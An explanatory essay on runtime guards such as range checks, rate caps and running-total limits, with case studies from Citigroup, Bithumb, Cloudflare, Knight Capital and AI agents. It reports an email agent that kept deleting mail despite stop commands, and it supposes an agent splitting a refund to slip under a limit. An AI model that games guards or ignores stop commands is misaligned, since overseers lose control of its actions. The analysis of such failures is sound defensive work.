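# Absurdity bounds and plausibility monitors as runtime guards on autonomous actions

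## What a runtime guard is and why one might work

A runtime guard is a check that runs while an automated system is acting and can block, delay, change or flag an action. Stock exchanges, chemical plants, aircraft and cloud platforms use such checks. Developers now also put them around AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Many guards are crude checks that compare one number with a limit and use no other information about the situation. Whether such a crude check prevents real harm depends on a few assumptions, which this section explains after defining its terms.

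Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds, and the shop owes a customer 100 dollars. The agent works in cents but the payment tool takes dollars, so the agent requests a refund of 10,000 dollars by mistake. A short piece of code between the agent and the tool holds any refund above 1,000 dollars until someone in accounts approves it. A clerk checks the order, and the customer gets 100 dollars. The code checks only whether a refund is above the limit, not whether it is correct, so a mistaken refund of 900 dollars would have gone through.

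People make the same kind of error without AI. Fortune (2022) reported that staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com typed a Melbourne customer's account number into the payment field and sent her 10.5 million dollars instead of 100, and that the company took seven months to notice.

### The parts of a guard

What a guard can catch depends on the quantity it measures. pashpashpash's *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* reports that in February 2026 an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a token and instead gave away its entire holding, worth about $450,000. (The OECD's incident entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), puts the loss at $441,000.) A guard that counted transfers would have recorded only one, while a guard that measured dollar value would have recorded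 a gift about 1,500 times the intended size.

The limit at which the guard fires can be a fixed number, like the 1,000 dollars above, or it can come from the agent's past behaviour, a second measurement, or a model of what is physically possible. Comparing each refund with its order would also catch the mistaken 900-dollar refund, but the guard would need access to the order database and would rely on its data being correct. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) similarly divides monitoring into what to monitor, the criteria for judging it, and the trigger for a response. Some of the monitors it describes are slow, such as a count of objects missed across a whole fleet of vehicles.

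When an action fails the check, the guard can block it, pause it, ask a person, or let it through and raise an alert. It can also clamp, which means replacing an excessive value with the limit itself. For a control signal that must stay between −1 and 1, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the clamp as max(−1, min(1, u)), where u is the requested value. Clamping works well for a steering command but would work poorly for the refund, since reducing 10,000 to 1,000 would still send the customer ten times too much.

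Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers a comparable set of responses. Users can attach hooks, which are small scripts that run at set points, such as just before a tool call. A hook can deny the call, ask the user, allow it or defer it. If several hooks disagree, the most restrictive decision applies.

Finally, guards differ in who may override them. A limit is soft if the person or system it applies to can override it by insisting, and hard if they cannot. The refund limit is hard even though the clerk in accounts can approve the agent's request, because the limit applies to the agent and the agent cannot approve its own request.

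### The kinds of guard

The table gives the main kinds, each with a version for the refund agent.

| Kind | What it tests or does | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Whether one value lies between a fixed minimum and maximum | Each refund lies between 0 and 1,000 dollars |
| Absurdity bound | Whether a value lies so far outside the ordinary that almost only an error or an attack would produce it | No refund exceeds 50,000 dollars, in a shop whose dearest product costs 2,000 |
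| Order-of-magnitude alarm | Whether a value is some multiple, such as ten times, of what is usual for that actor or task | No refund exceeds ten times the agent's typical one |
| Rate cap | How much, how often or how fast something changes in a given time | At most 20 refunds an hour |
| Running-total cap | The sum of many actions, each of which may look ordinary | At most 20,000 dollars before someone renews the budget |
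| Plausibility monitor | Whether a value agrees with other measurements or with a model of what is possible | No refund exceeds the price of the order |
| Interlock | An independent device or program forces a machine into a safe state when a condition fails | A separate service cuts off payments when the refund account is empty |

These kinds of guard can overlap. A daily budget, for example, caps both a rate and a running total. Markets also have their own kind, the circuit breaker, which halts or restricts trading after a large price move.

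"Absurdity bound" usefully describes where the limit sits, and an engineer asked for one would probably build a range check with very wide limits. The established names are range check, interlock and plausibility check, but usage varies. Hobbs and colleagues write of "reasonableness checks" on incoming data, and list safety filtering, sandboxing and emergency braking among the names that different fields use for much the same idea.

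A guard trips when it fires and its reaction begins. The fallback action is what the system does instead from then on. A false alarm is a trip on a harmless action. A miss is a harmful action that doesn't trip the guard. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any check applies. It is usually tiny, so false alarms can outnumber real catches even for an accurate guard.

### Permissions, filters and prompts

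*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and moves money under three rules. It must never email personal information to anyone off an approved list, never send one recipient more than a set sum in a day, and send nothing once the user has revoked its access. Ray uses "guardrails" for the enforcement of all three, but it helps to separate them here. The daily cap needs only a simple guard, made of a counter and a comparison. The rule about revoked access concerns permission, or whether the assistant may act at all. The rule about personal information needs a content filter to read each email and judge what it means, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

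Permissions and guards check different things, though they often share the same code. *Agentao* (2026), a design for running AI agents, passes each proposed tool call through one function that returns allow, prompt or deny, with hardline safety checks placed ahead of the ordinary rules. In *Agent libOS* (2026), another such design, a budget limits how much otherwise admissible work may run but does not authorise any of it. An action of a reasonable size can also be unauthorised, such as a second refund of 100 dollars for the same order, which passes every range check in the table. *LEANGUARD* (2026) makes permission depend on such things as earlier actions and whether someone has already attempted the operation.

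An instruction in a prompt is not a guard, however firmly worded, because it exists only as text in the agent's working memory and can disappear with that text. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. This worked for weeks on a test inbox. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that on her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and started deleting emails, and Yue ran to the computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the loss to context compaction, in which the software summarises older messages to free up room, and records that repeated commands to stop had no effect.

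*Agent Contracts* (2026) makes the same distinction. Prompts that tell an agent how much budget remains work only if the agent cooperates. After each action, an external monitor counts what the agent has used and halts it at the limit, whether or not it cooperates. A single model call can still overshoot the limit, because the monitor can count the text a call consumed only once the call has ended.

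### The doer and the checker

The external monitor is an instance of a much older design with two components, a doer and a checker. The doer does the work and can be as complicated as the work demands. The checker decides whether what the doer proposes goes ahead. In the general form that Hobbs and colleagues give, the doer requests a control input, and the checker uses that request and the machine's current state to determine which input to pass on. The checker must first keep the machine within its safety constraints. Subject to that, it should change the requested input as little as possible, which usually means passing it through unchanged.

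A runtime guard can monitor a person's actions as well as a machine's. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, which did not require identifying the cause of the dive. It then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the terrain.

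The arrangement is appealing because checking often takes much less work than doing. MIT CSAIL, describing a project on self-driving cars, cites the well-known gap in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one. A small checker is also easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying the checker gets no harder as the doer grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the verification when the doer changes. That is a considerable advantage for AI agents, whose underlying models change every few months.

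It is less clear how simple the checker can stay. A refund limit needs only one number, but a checker for a self-driving car needs the locations of obstacles, and Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) warn that complex perception makes even the monitor hard to verify. In their solution, certified control, the main controller supplies an argument that its proposed action is safe, and the monitor checks only that argument.

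Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe the more usual design for cars in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The checker builds its own map of free space, using simpler components than the doer's, and passes a planned path to the actuators only if the path lies entirely inside that map. The simpler components produce a less precise map, which can show an obstacle where the doer correctly detects open road. Designers may then want to let the doer overrule the checker on a particular path, but everyone would then have to trust the doer, which the checker was meant to make unnecessary.

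A checker is not always worth adding, because it increases cost and introduces more parts that can fail and another attack surface. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one when a simple controller would do the job or when testing can verify the doer exhaustively.

### Five premises

The case for simple guards depends on five premises. If all five hold for a given system, a guard should prevent serious harm with tolerable drawbacks.

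1. Serious errors produce values far from ordinary ones. The Crypto.com payment was about 100,000 times too large, and almost any limit would have stopped it. What would count against the premise is damage done by actions that look normal one at a time. Deleting an email is about as ordinary as an action gets, and Yue's agent did its harm by repeating it. A refund of the right size to the wrong person is worse still for a guard, since no cap on amounts or totals would notice.

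2. Someone can place a limit between the ordinary and the harmful. This asks for more than the premise about errors, because the largest legitimate action has to fall below the smallest one that does serious damage. If the shop sometimes refunds 8,000 dollars and a wrong refund of 5,000 would hurt it, no fixed number will do. The limit also has to leave room for the reaction. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it will. In units where the hardest possible braking is 1, the highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is √(2d), so a speed of 10 is safe at a distance of 50 and far too fast at a distance of 2. Sometimes engineers can find the gap by experiment. For Auto GCAS, a study had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they had had enough. Its designers concluded that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not annoy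 an alert pilot, who would have acted already. Overlap between legitimate and damaging values would count against the premise, as would ordinary values that drift over time.

3. The check does not fail together with what it checks. The agent that gave away its tokens did check its balance. A crash had wiped its working memory, including the fact that it already owned about 52 million tokens. It looked at the wallet after buying 300 dollars' worth instead of before, and took everything in it for the new purchase. A guard can share a mistake with the doer in quieter ways. If the programmer of the refund limit also believed that amounts arrive in cents, the guard would read 10,000 as 100 dollars and let it pass. Mehmed and colleagues place the doer and the parts of the checker in separate fault-containment regions, so that a fault in one does not spread to another. The evidence to look for is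 accidents in which doer and checker relied on the same sensor, data feed or false belief, or in which the guard needed the failed system's help to stop it.

4. The reaction does less harm than the action. Holding a refund for an hour costs little. Braking hard on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision, as Mehmed and colleagues point out. The designers of Auto GCAS took the danger seriously enough to rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, for instance, and it stands down when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could have it roll inverted and pull into the ground. Losses that began with a needless trip would count against the premise. So would systems that have no safe state to fall back to. A guard that only raises an alert can get by with a much weaker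 version of it.

5. The guard stays in force. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and the designers had included an off switch because pilots trusted the system more with one. Software guards can lapse with less drama. In Claude Code one setting disables a user's hooks, and by default a hook that crashes will, in most cases, let the action proceed. Gaming is the other way a guard loses its force. An agent that learns that the shop holds refunds above 1,000 dollars can send 10,000 as ten payments of 1,000, and it needs no ill intent to do so, only a task to finish and an error message describing the limit. Frequent overrides, limits that people keep raising after complaints, and actions that cluster just below a threshold would all be evidence against this premise.

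## Limits on the size of a single action

A range check or an order-of-magnitude alarm takes a few lines of code, and either should stop a payment or trade that is thousands of times too large. How well they work in practice depends on which quantity they limit and what the software does when a value exceeds the limit.

### Fixed and relative limits

The refund agent's range check allows refunds from 0 to 1,000 dollars. The upper limit stops inflated refunds, and the lower limit stops negative ones, which would charge the customer. Someone has to choose these limits, usually by adding a margin to the largest legitimate value so far, and revise them as the business changes. The same range also has to work for every customer it covers. If wholesale customers sometimes get 5,000 dollars back, a limit high enough for them will catch few inflated refunds on phone cases.

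An order-of-magnitude alarm adapts to the actor or task. For a value x and a usual value u, it fires when

|log₁₀(x / u)| > k

The logarithm measures how far a value is from the usual one in powers of ten, and the absolute value drops the sign. Ten times the usual value and a tenth of it both score 1, and a hundred times scores 2. With k = 1, the alarm fires on anything more than ten times the usual value or less than a tenth of it. If the usual refund is 100 dollars, the mistaken request for 10,000 dollars scores 2 and trips the alarm, while the mistaken refund of 900 dollars scores 0.95 and passes. The Crypto.com payment would score about 5.

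The choice of k is a trade between false alarms and misses. Suppose the logarithms of legitimate refunds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of refunds lie within a factor of 3.2 of the usual one. At k = 1, about 4.6 percent of legitimate refunds trip the alarm, which for a shop with 1,000 refunds a day means 46 false alarms daily. At k = 1.5 the shop gets fewer than three a day, and at k = 2 about one every two weeks. (Real payments tend to have more extreme values than a bell curve, so these figures are optimistic.)

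That seems to favour k = 2, but confusing cents with dollars multiplies an amount by exactly 100, so a usual refund with that mistake scores exactly 2 and doesn't trigger the alarm. The test also compares the result with the usual value, not the correct one, so a mistake on a small action can produce a value within the normal range of large ones. If a customer owed 20 dollars gets 2,000, the refund is a hundred times too large but scores only 1.3.

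The lower half of the test is optional. A refund of 5 dollars rarely does serious harm, so the shop could drop the absolute value and halve its false alarms. It should keep both halves if a value that is far too small could do damage, such as a price entered in the wrong currency.

The average of past actions is a poor choice for the usual value, u, because one error can raise it sharply. After nine refunds of 100 dollars and one mistaken refund of 10,000, the average is 1,090. With k = 1 the alarm now fires only above 10,900 dollars, so the same mistake would pass the second time. The median, or middle value in sorted order, is still 100. If u is calculated from a long history, it lags behind as a business grows, but a very short history lets it rise with each large action. For example, if u is the previous action, the sequence 100, 900, 8,100, 72,900 never trips the alarm.

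With too little history, the test is close to useless. An agent whose only refund so far was 5 dollars would trigger the alarm with an ordinary refund of 60. An agent with no history has no u at all, and if the software records the missing value as zero, the division fails. Designers can use the median of similar agents, or rely on a fixed range until the agent has made about 30 refunds. The fixed range is worth keeping after that, since bad data can't change it. In stock markets, a better source is a stock's average daily volume, the number of its shares that change hands on a typical day. It comes from everyone's trading, so it provides a usual value for a stock even when a trader has never traded it.

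### Citigroup's basket of $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what each of the firm's limits did that morning.

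The trader was hedging part of a client's deal with a basket, a set of orders in many stocks that a desk trades together. The order software had two fields for the basket's size, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed the dollar value, 58 million, into the field for units. One unit cost $7,684.40, so the basket was about 7,700 times too large, which is 3.9 on the logarithmic scale. Mixing up units often produces errors this big because the basket is wrong by a factor equal to the conversion rate between the two units.

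The trader did check the total, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by an index price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. An order-of-magnitude alarm that read the faulty field and ignored the minus sign would have divided 58 million by 58 million and returned a score of 0.

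The software then checked the order for each stock separately against two hard limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares. Both limits triggered, cancelling 58 of the 349 stock orders. The cancelled orders were worth $248 billion, and the remaining 291 were worth $196 billion.

So much got through because the value limit was far larger than an ordinary order. The basket that the trader intended averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the $2 billion limit was some 12,000 times the size of an ordinary order, and the mistaken basket was only 7,700 times too large. Its average order was worth about $1.3 billion and passed. The value limit could stop only orders well above that average, and it would not have cancelled any if the index had given every stock the same weight. With 349 stocks, a limit of $2 billion each allows a basket of up to $698 billion.

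Cancelling orders one by one also left a basket that nobody had intended to sell. The 58 cancelled orders included the largest positions, so the remaining orders no longer tracked the index.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, but its London desk did not. The New York software had enforced a limit since May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. That was almost four times the exposure from the client's whole deal, about $1.1 billion, and less than a hundredth of the value of the mistaken basket, so a limit could easily separate ordinary baskets from absurd ones. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order.

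That conclusion is probably right, but London did have a soft limit of $100 million on the basket's total. The limit triggered a warning that the software couldn't calculate the total because it lacked market data. A hard limit that used the same calculation would have worked only if it also treated an unknown total as a breach. The software could evidently get the number another way, because a later confirmation window displayed the remaining $196 billion.

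A relative limit would also have worked. For orders that took a different route to the market, Citigroup had a hard limit at 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume. According to the FCA, that limit would have stopped every order in the basket. On the trader's route, the corresponding limit was a soft one at 30 percent. However, a hard limit at 95 percent would also block some genuine orders, such as a client order in May 2018 that came to 1.5 times the average daily volume. Citigroup's staff split that order in two after an exchange rejected it as too large.

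A single pop-up window listed 711 warnings, most of them from the soft limits, and showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on the window that displayed $196 billion. Frequent warnings encourage the habit of overriding them without reading them all.

The amounts that the regulators give for what the controls stopped seem to disagree. The PRA writes that orders worth $196 billion reached the firm's trading system. In its press release the FCA has controls blocking $255 billion and $189 billion going forward. The difference is seven orders worth $7 billion that the trading system refused on arrival. The full sequence, from the FCA's notice, is this:

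| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by the two hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

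So $248 billion plus $7 billion makes the $255 billion in the press release. The seven orders failed because of missing data and because some markets had closed for a holiday, so the size limits deserve no credit for them. (The last subtraction gives $26 billion and not $24.6 billion. Rounding might explain that, or the $1.4 billion already sold.)

Those sales happened because the algorithm started at once, cutting each order into small pieces and scheduling them over the rest of the day. Other controls later suspended most of the orders, mainly because they were sending messages too fast. One control suspended an order if the stock's price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived, but it stopped only eight orders. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had never reviewed it.

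At 09:07, about eleven minutes after the order went in, the trader opened a risk screen and saw that the desk had sold far more than it should have. They cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader intended but only 0.3 percent of the mistaken basket. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

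The hard limits on size blocked $248 billion of the order, but this only reduced it from 7,700 times too large to 3,400 times too large, which was still far more than the market could absorb. The slow selling schedule and the later suspensions limited the damage until the trader noticed the error.

Within two weeks Citigroup had given London the $4 billion basket limit, cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and extended the hard limit on daily volume to the trader's route. The basket limit now catches the same mistake if the intended sale is above about $520,000. But someone who meant to sell $500,000 and used the wrong field would create a basket of $3.8 billion, with an average of $11 million per stock. Both dollar limits would probably let it through, though the volume limit might stop some of it. An order-of-magnitude alarm would do better, because if the desk's usual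 basket were $58 million, the mistaken one would score 1.8.

Limits also need to be protected from unauthorized changes by the people they constrain. According to the PRA, traders using another Citigroup system changed the maximum size of a quote about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. They raised the maximum in 31 of those changes.

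### What the EU rules require

Citigroup was not free to do without such limits. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them, and the FCA lists price, value and volume among the things they must check. The detailed rules are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known in the industry as RTS 6. It requires four limits on every order a firm enters:

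- Price collars, which block or cancel an order whose price falls outside set bounds.
- A maximum order value.
- A maximum order volume, meaning the number of shares or other units.
- A maximum number of messages, so that a firm doesn't flood an exchange with new, changed and cancelled orders.

RTS 6 also requires a cap on how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy before a person re-enables it, along with limits on the firm's market and credit risk. A trader cannot override these limits alone. The firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

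RTS 6 lets firms choose their own limits, and its maximum order value applies to each order separately, so a basket of 349 stocks is checked as 349 orders. Citigroup had a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order, so it would have passed a checklist on those two items. The FCA could still fine the firm because British rules also require appropriate thresholds and systems that prevent erroneous orders.

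### Bithumb and the limit that nobody had set

Some of Citigroup's limits fired but were too loose, while no size limit seems to have applied at Bithumb, a large South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. On the evening of 6 February 2026, an employee paying out prizes from a "random box" promotion entered the amounts in bitcoin instead of won. The prizes were meant to range from 2,000 to 50,000 won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *They Promised 2,000 Won, but Hundreds of Billions Landed*, and Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026) puts the intended total at 620,000 won, or around $400. Bithumb credited its customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth about 61 trillion won, or roughly $40 billion.

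One bitcoin cost about 98 million won, so the payout was about 98 million times too large. It scores 8 on the logarithmic test, the highest of any case here.

Reports disagree on how many people received the coins. Bithumb's notice the next day, relayed in Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*, mentions 695 people. The Korea Times (2026) reports 249, based on data that the Financial Supervisory Service and the exchanges later gave to a member of parliament. Only the official figure of 249 fits the other facts, because each winner received at least 2,000 bitcoins, so 620,000 bitcoins could have gone to at most 310 people. Among 249 people, the average is 2,490 each. The 695 may have been everyone who bought a box.

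Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary committee that an earlier version of the payment system had required several people to approve a payout, but that the company had left this step out during an upgrade. Lee also conceded that the system could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoins, nearly half of all that can ever exist, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

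An obvious limit is the number of coins the exchange holds. Bithumb had reported holding 42,794 bitcoins at the end of September 2025, so a check against that number would have blocked the payout, which was more than 14 times as large. But the same check would have allowed a mistaken payout of 40,000 bitcoins, nearly all of which would have belonged to customers, because Bithumb itself owned only 175. A company should pay prizes out of its own property, so 175 is a better ceiling, although even 175 bitcoins were worth about 28,000 times the prize money.

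The promotion's budget would have been a much tighter limit than either, but someone would have had to record the 620,000 won figure separately from the payout. South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) settled on this approach after inspecting the five largest exchanges. Its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) requires them to automatically block any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. A third party must also check the entry, and larger payments need more approvals.

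Another exchange, Upbit, told Financial News (2026) that it pays event rewards by transferring assets it has set aside beforehand, instead of generating new numbers in its ledger. With this design, an employee who enters the wrong unit can't lose more than the prize account holds.

Bithumb had no limit to block the payout beforehand, so it had to notice the mistake afterwards. The Bank of Korea's analysis, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*, found that noticing took 20 minutes and responding took another 20. Bithumb compared its ledger with its actual coins only once a day. Its fraud detection system didn't work properly, and an employee discovered the payout by looking at a test account. The FSC now requires a comparison every five minutes, with an automatic halt if the mismatch is large. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the head of the Financial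 Supervisory Service thinks even five minutes is very long. The comparison can shorten the time in which people can sell coins that don't exist, but it can't prevent a mistaken payout because it runs afterwards.

The damage was small for an error of this size. Winners sold 1,788 bitcoins, about 0.3 percent of what they had received. The price on Bithumb fell from around 98 million won to 81 million, and other customers lost about a billion won through panic selling and forced sales. Bithumb later paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation. The coins existed only as entries in the company's own ledger, so Bithumb could reverse more than 99 percent of the payout by editing the entries. It bought real bitcoins elsewhere to cover the coins winners had sold. A company that sends money or coins outside its own ledger usually can't reverse the payment, so it has to check the payment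 before sending it.

### A limit that crashed the program

Both of these cases show the need for more limits, or tighter ones. The Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 shows what can go wrong after a limit is triggered. Cloudflare carries web traffic for many sites and filters out automated visitors, or bots. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. It bases the score on a list of request traits, called features, and Cloudflare's systems send a new list to every machine in the network every few minutes.

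The software on those machines accepted at most 200 features. Cloudflare had set this limit so it could reserve memory in advance, and it was using only about 60. After engineers changed the access permissions on a database, a query that built the feature list began to return duplicate rows, and the list grew past 200 (Cloudflare, 2025).

The limit check detected the bad file and returned an error, as it should. But the code that called the check assumed it would always succeed, and used a Rust instruction that stops the program on an error. That program was the proxy that carries customers' traffic, so visitors to sites across the network got an error page. Most traffic didn't recover for about three hours.

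The file was faulty, and the limit tripped correctly. The harm came entirely from the software's reaction, which was far worse than anything a few hundred duplicate features would have done to bot filtering. Each machine had been running on a good list minutes earlier, so the software could have rejected the new file and kept the old one. Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage in much the same way, by restoring an earlier version of the file by hand.

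For customers still on an older version of the proxy, the software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Requests with that score counted as likely bots, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block likely bots turned away large numbers of real people. Citigroup's software had similarly put −1 in place of a missing price. Both programs should have marked the value as unknown instead of supplying a made-up number that later steps treated as real.

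The crashes were also hard to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the system produced a good file in some cycles and a bad one in others, and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers initially suspected an attack. Cloudflare's planned repairs include checking the files its own systems generate as strictly as those from users, and reviewing how each part of the proxy handles errors.

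## Limits on rate and running total

A range check that passes one refund of 100 dollars will also pass the same refund 10,000 times in a row, costing the shop a million dollars. A clerk who paid the same customer over and over would get suspicious fairly soon, but software can repeat an action thousands of times before anyone looks. To stop the series, a guard needs a record of earlier actions, and designers have to decide which actions to count and when to drop them from the count.

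### Windows, buckets and totals

Suppose the shop caps its agent at 20 refunds an hour. The simplest guard, a counter that resets on the hour, would let the agent send 20 refunds at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. A sliding window prevents this. The guard stores the time of every refund, and when a new request arrives, it discards the times that are more than an hour old and refuses the request if 20 remain. No 60-minute period can then contain more than 20 refunds. Storing one time per recent action is trivial for a shop but less so for a system that acts thousands of times a second.

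A token bucket needs only two stored numbers, the tokens left and the time of the last update. Each action uses up a token, and the guard refuses any action that finds the bucket empty. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket reaches its capacity B:

tokens = min(B, tokens + r × time since the last update)

Suppose the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains one every three minutes. The agent has been idle all evening, so the bucket is full. At 11 p.m. a bug makes the agent request a 100-dollar refund every second. The first 20 refunds go through in 20 seconds. After that, one goes through every three minutes, or 20 more by midnight. In that hour the shop pays 40 refunds worth 4,000 dollars, out of 3,600 requests worth 360,000 dollars. In general, a bucket that holds B tokens and refills at rate r allows at most B + rT actions in a period of length T. It allows a burst after a quiet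 spell, which suits a shop with busy Monday mornings, and limits the average over long periods to about r.

The token bucket slows the loop but does not stop it. By 8 a.m. the shop has paid 200 refunds, and it will keep paying 20 an hour until someone notices.

A running-total cap does stop the loop, because the guard adds up the refunds and refuses any that would take the total past a ceiling. With a ceiling of 20,000 dollars, the loop stops at 8 a.m. and stays stopped until a person renews the budget. Without the token bucket, the shop would lose the same 20,000 dollars in a little over three minutes. The running-total cap limits how much the shop can lose, and the rate cap gives people time to notice before it loses that much.

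Limits on rate and running total both depend on when the guard counts each action. If the guard adds a refund to the total only when the bank confirms it, the agent can send hundreds more while confirmations are pending. Two copies of the agent can also check the total at the same instant, each find that one more refund is within the limit, and together exceed it. The guard should therefore check the total and reserve the money in a single step, before the refund goes out.

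### Knight Capital's 212 orders

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

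The router took each customer order, known as a parent order, and split it into smaller child orders for the exchanges. It still contained the code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a running-total cap, a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, if Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent was full.

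In July 2012 Knight wrote a new feature for the router and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on that server, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. (The SEC's press release gives the figure as more than 4 million orders, while the legal order refers to millions of orders and 4 million executions.) Citigroup's limits on single orders in 2022 were too loose, but even a very tight limit would have passed Knight's trades, which averaged about 100 shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares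 it didn't own.

Knight did have controls, and some of them came close to working:

- A price limit kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.
- Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order went into a holding account, the "33 Account", which had a limit of $2 million. Exceeding the limit had no effect on the router.
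- Senior staff saw large positions building up in that account at the open. The monitoring tool they used sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

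The emails began arriving an hour and a half before the market opened, so someone who read them could have prevented the whole loss. Once trading began, Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router, and its engineers tried to repair it while it ran. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those as well.

### What the market access rule requires

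Knight was already legally required to connect its limits to its orders. The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of bounds, either individually or over a short period.

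A broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule lets the firm set the thresholds, much as the EU's does. But its capital threshold applies to the sum of all orders, unlike the EU's maximum order value.

The SEC found that Knight broke the rule because no capital threshold could stop an order and the router had no adequate check on what it sent. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and decided that it complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Testing the controls against a hypothetical runaway router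 would probably have shown that the account limit did nothing when exceeded.

### When a connected cap would have stopped Knight

The long and short positions in the SEC's figures add up to $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily over the 45 minutes, Knight was adding about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second. It eventually lost about 7 cents for each dollar of this position. The table uses that ratio to give a rough estimate of the loss if a cap had blocked new orders once the position reached a given total.

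| Cap on the total position | Time until it trips | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None | never | $460 million |

The times in the table are less reliable than the losses. Power Peg ran on one server at first and on more later, so the position probably grew slowly at first and the caps would have tripped later than the table suggests. This has little effect on the losses, because the caps depend on the size of the position. If anything, the losses are probably too high, since buying less would have moved prices less. But they leave out orders already on their way to the exchanges, and each second of delay adds $2.5 million at the average pace.

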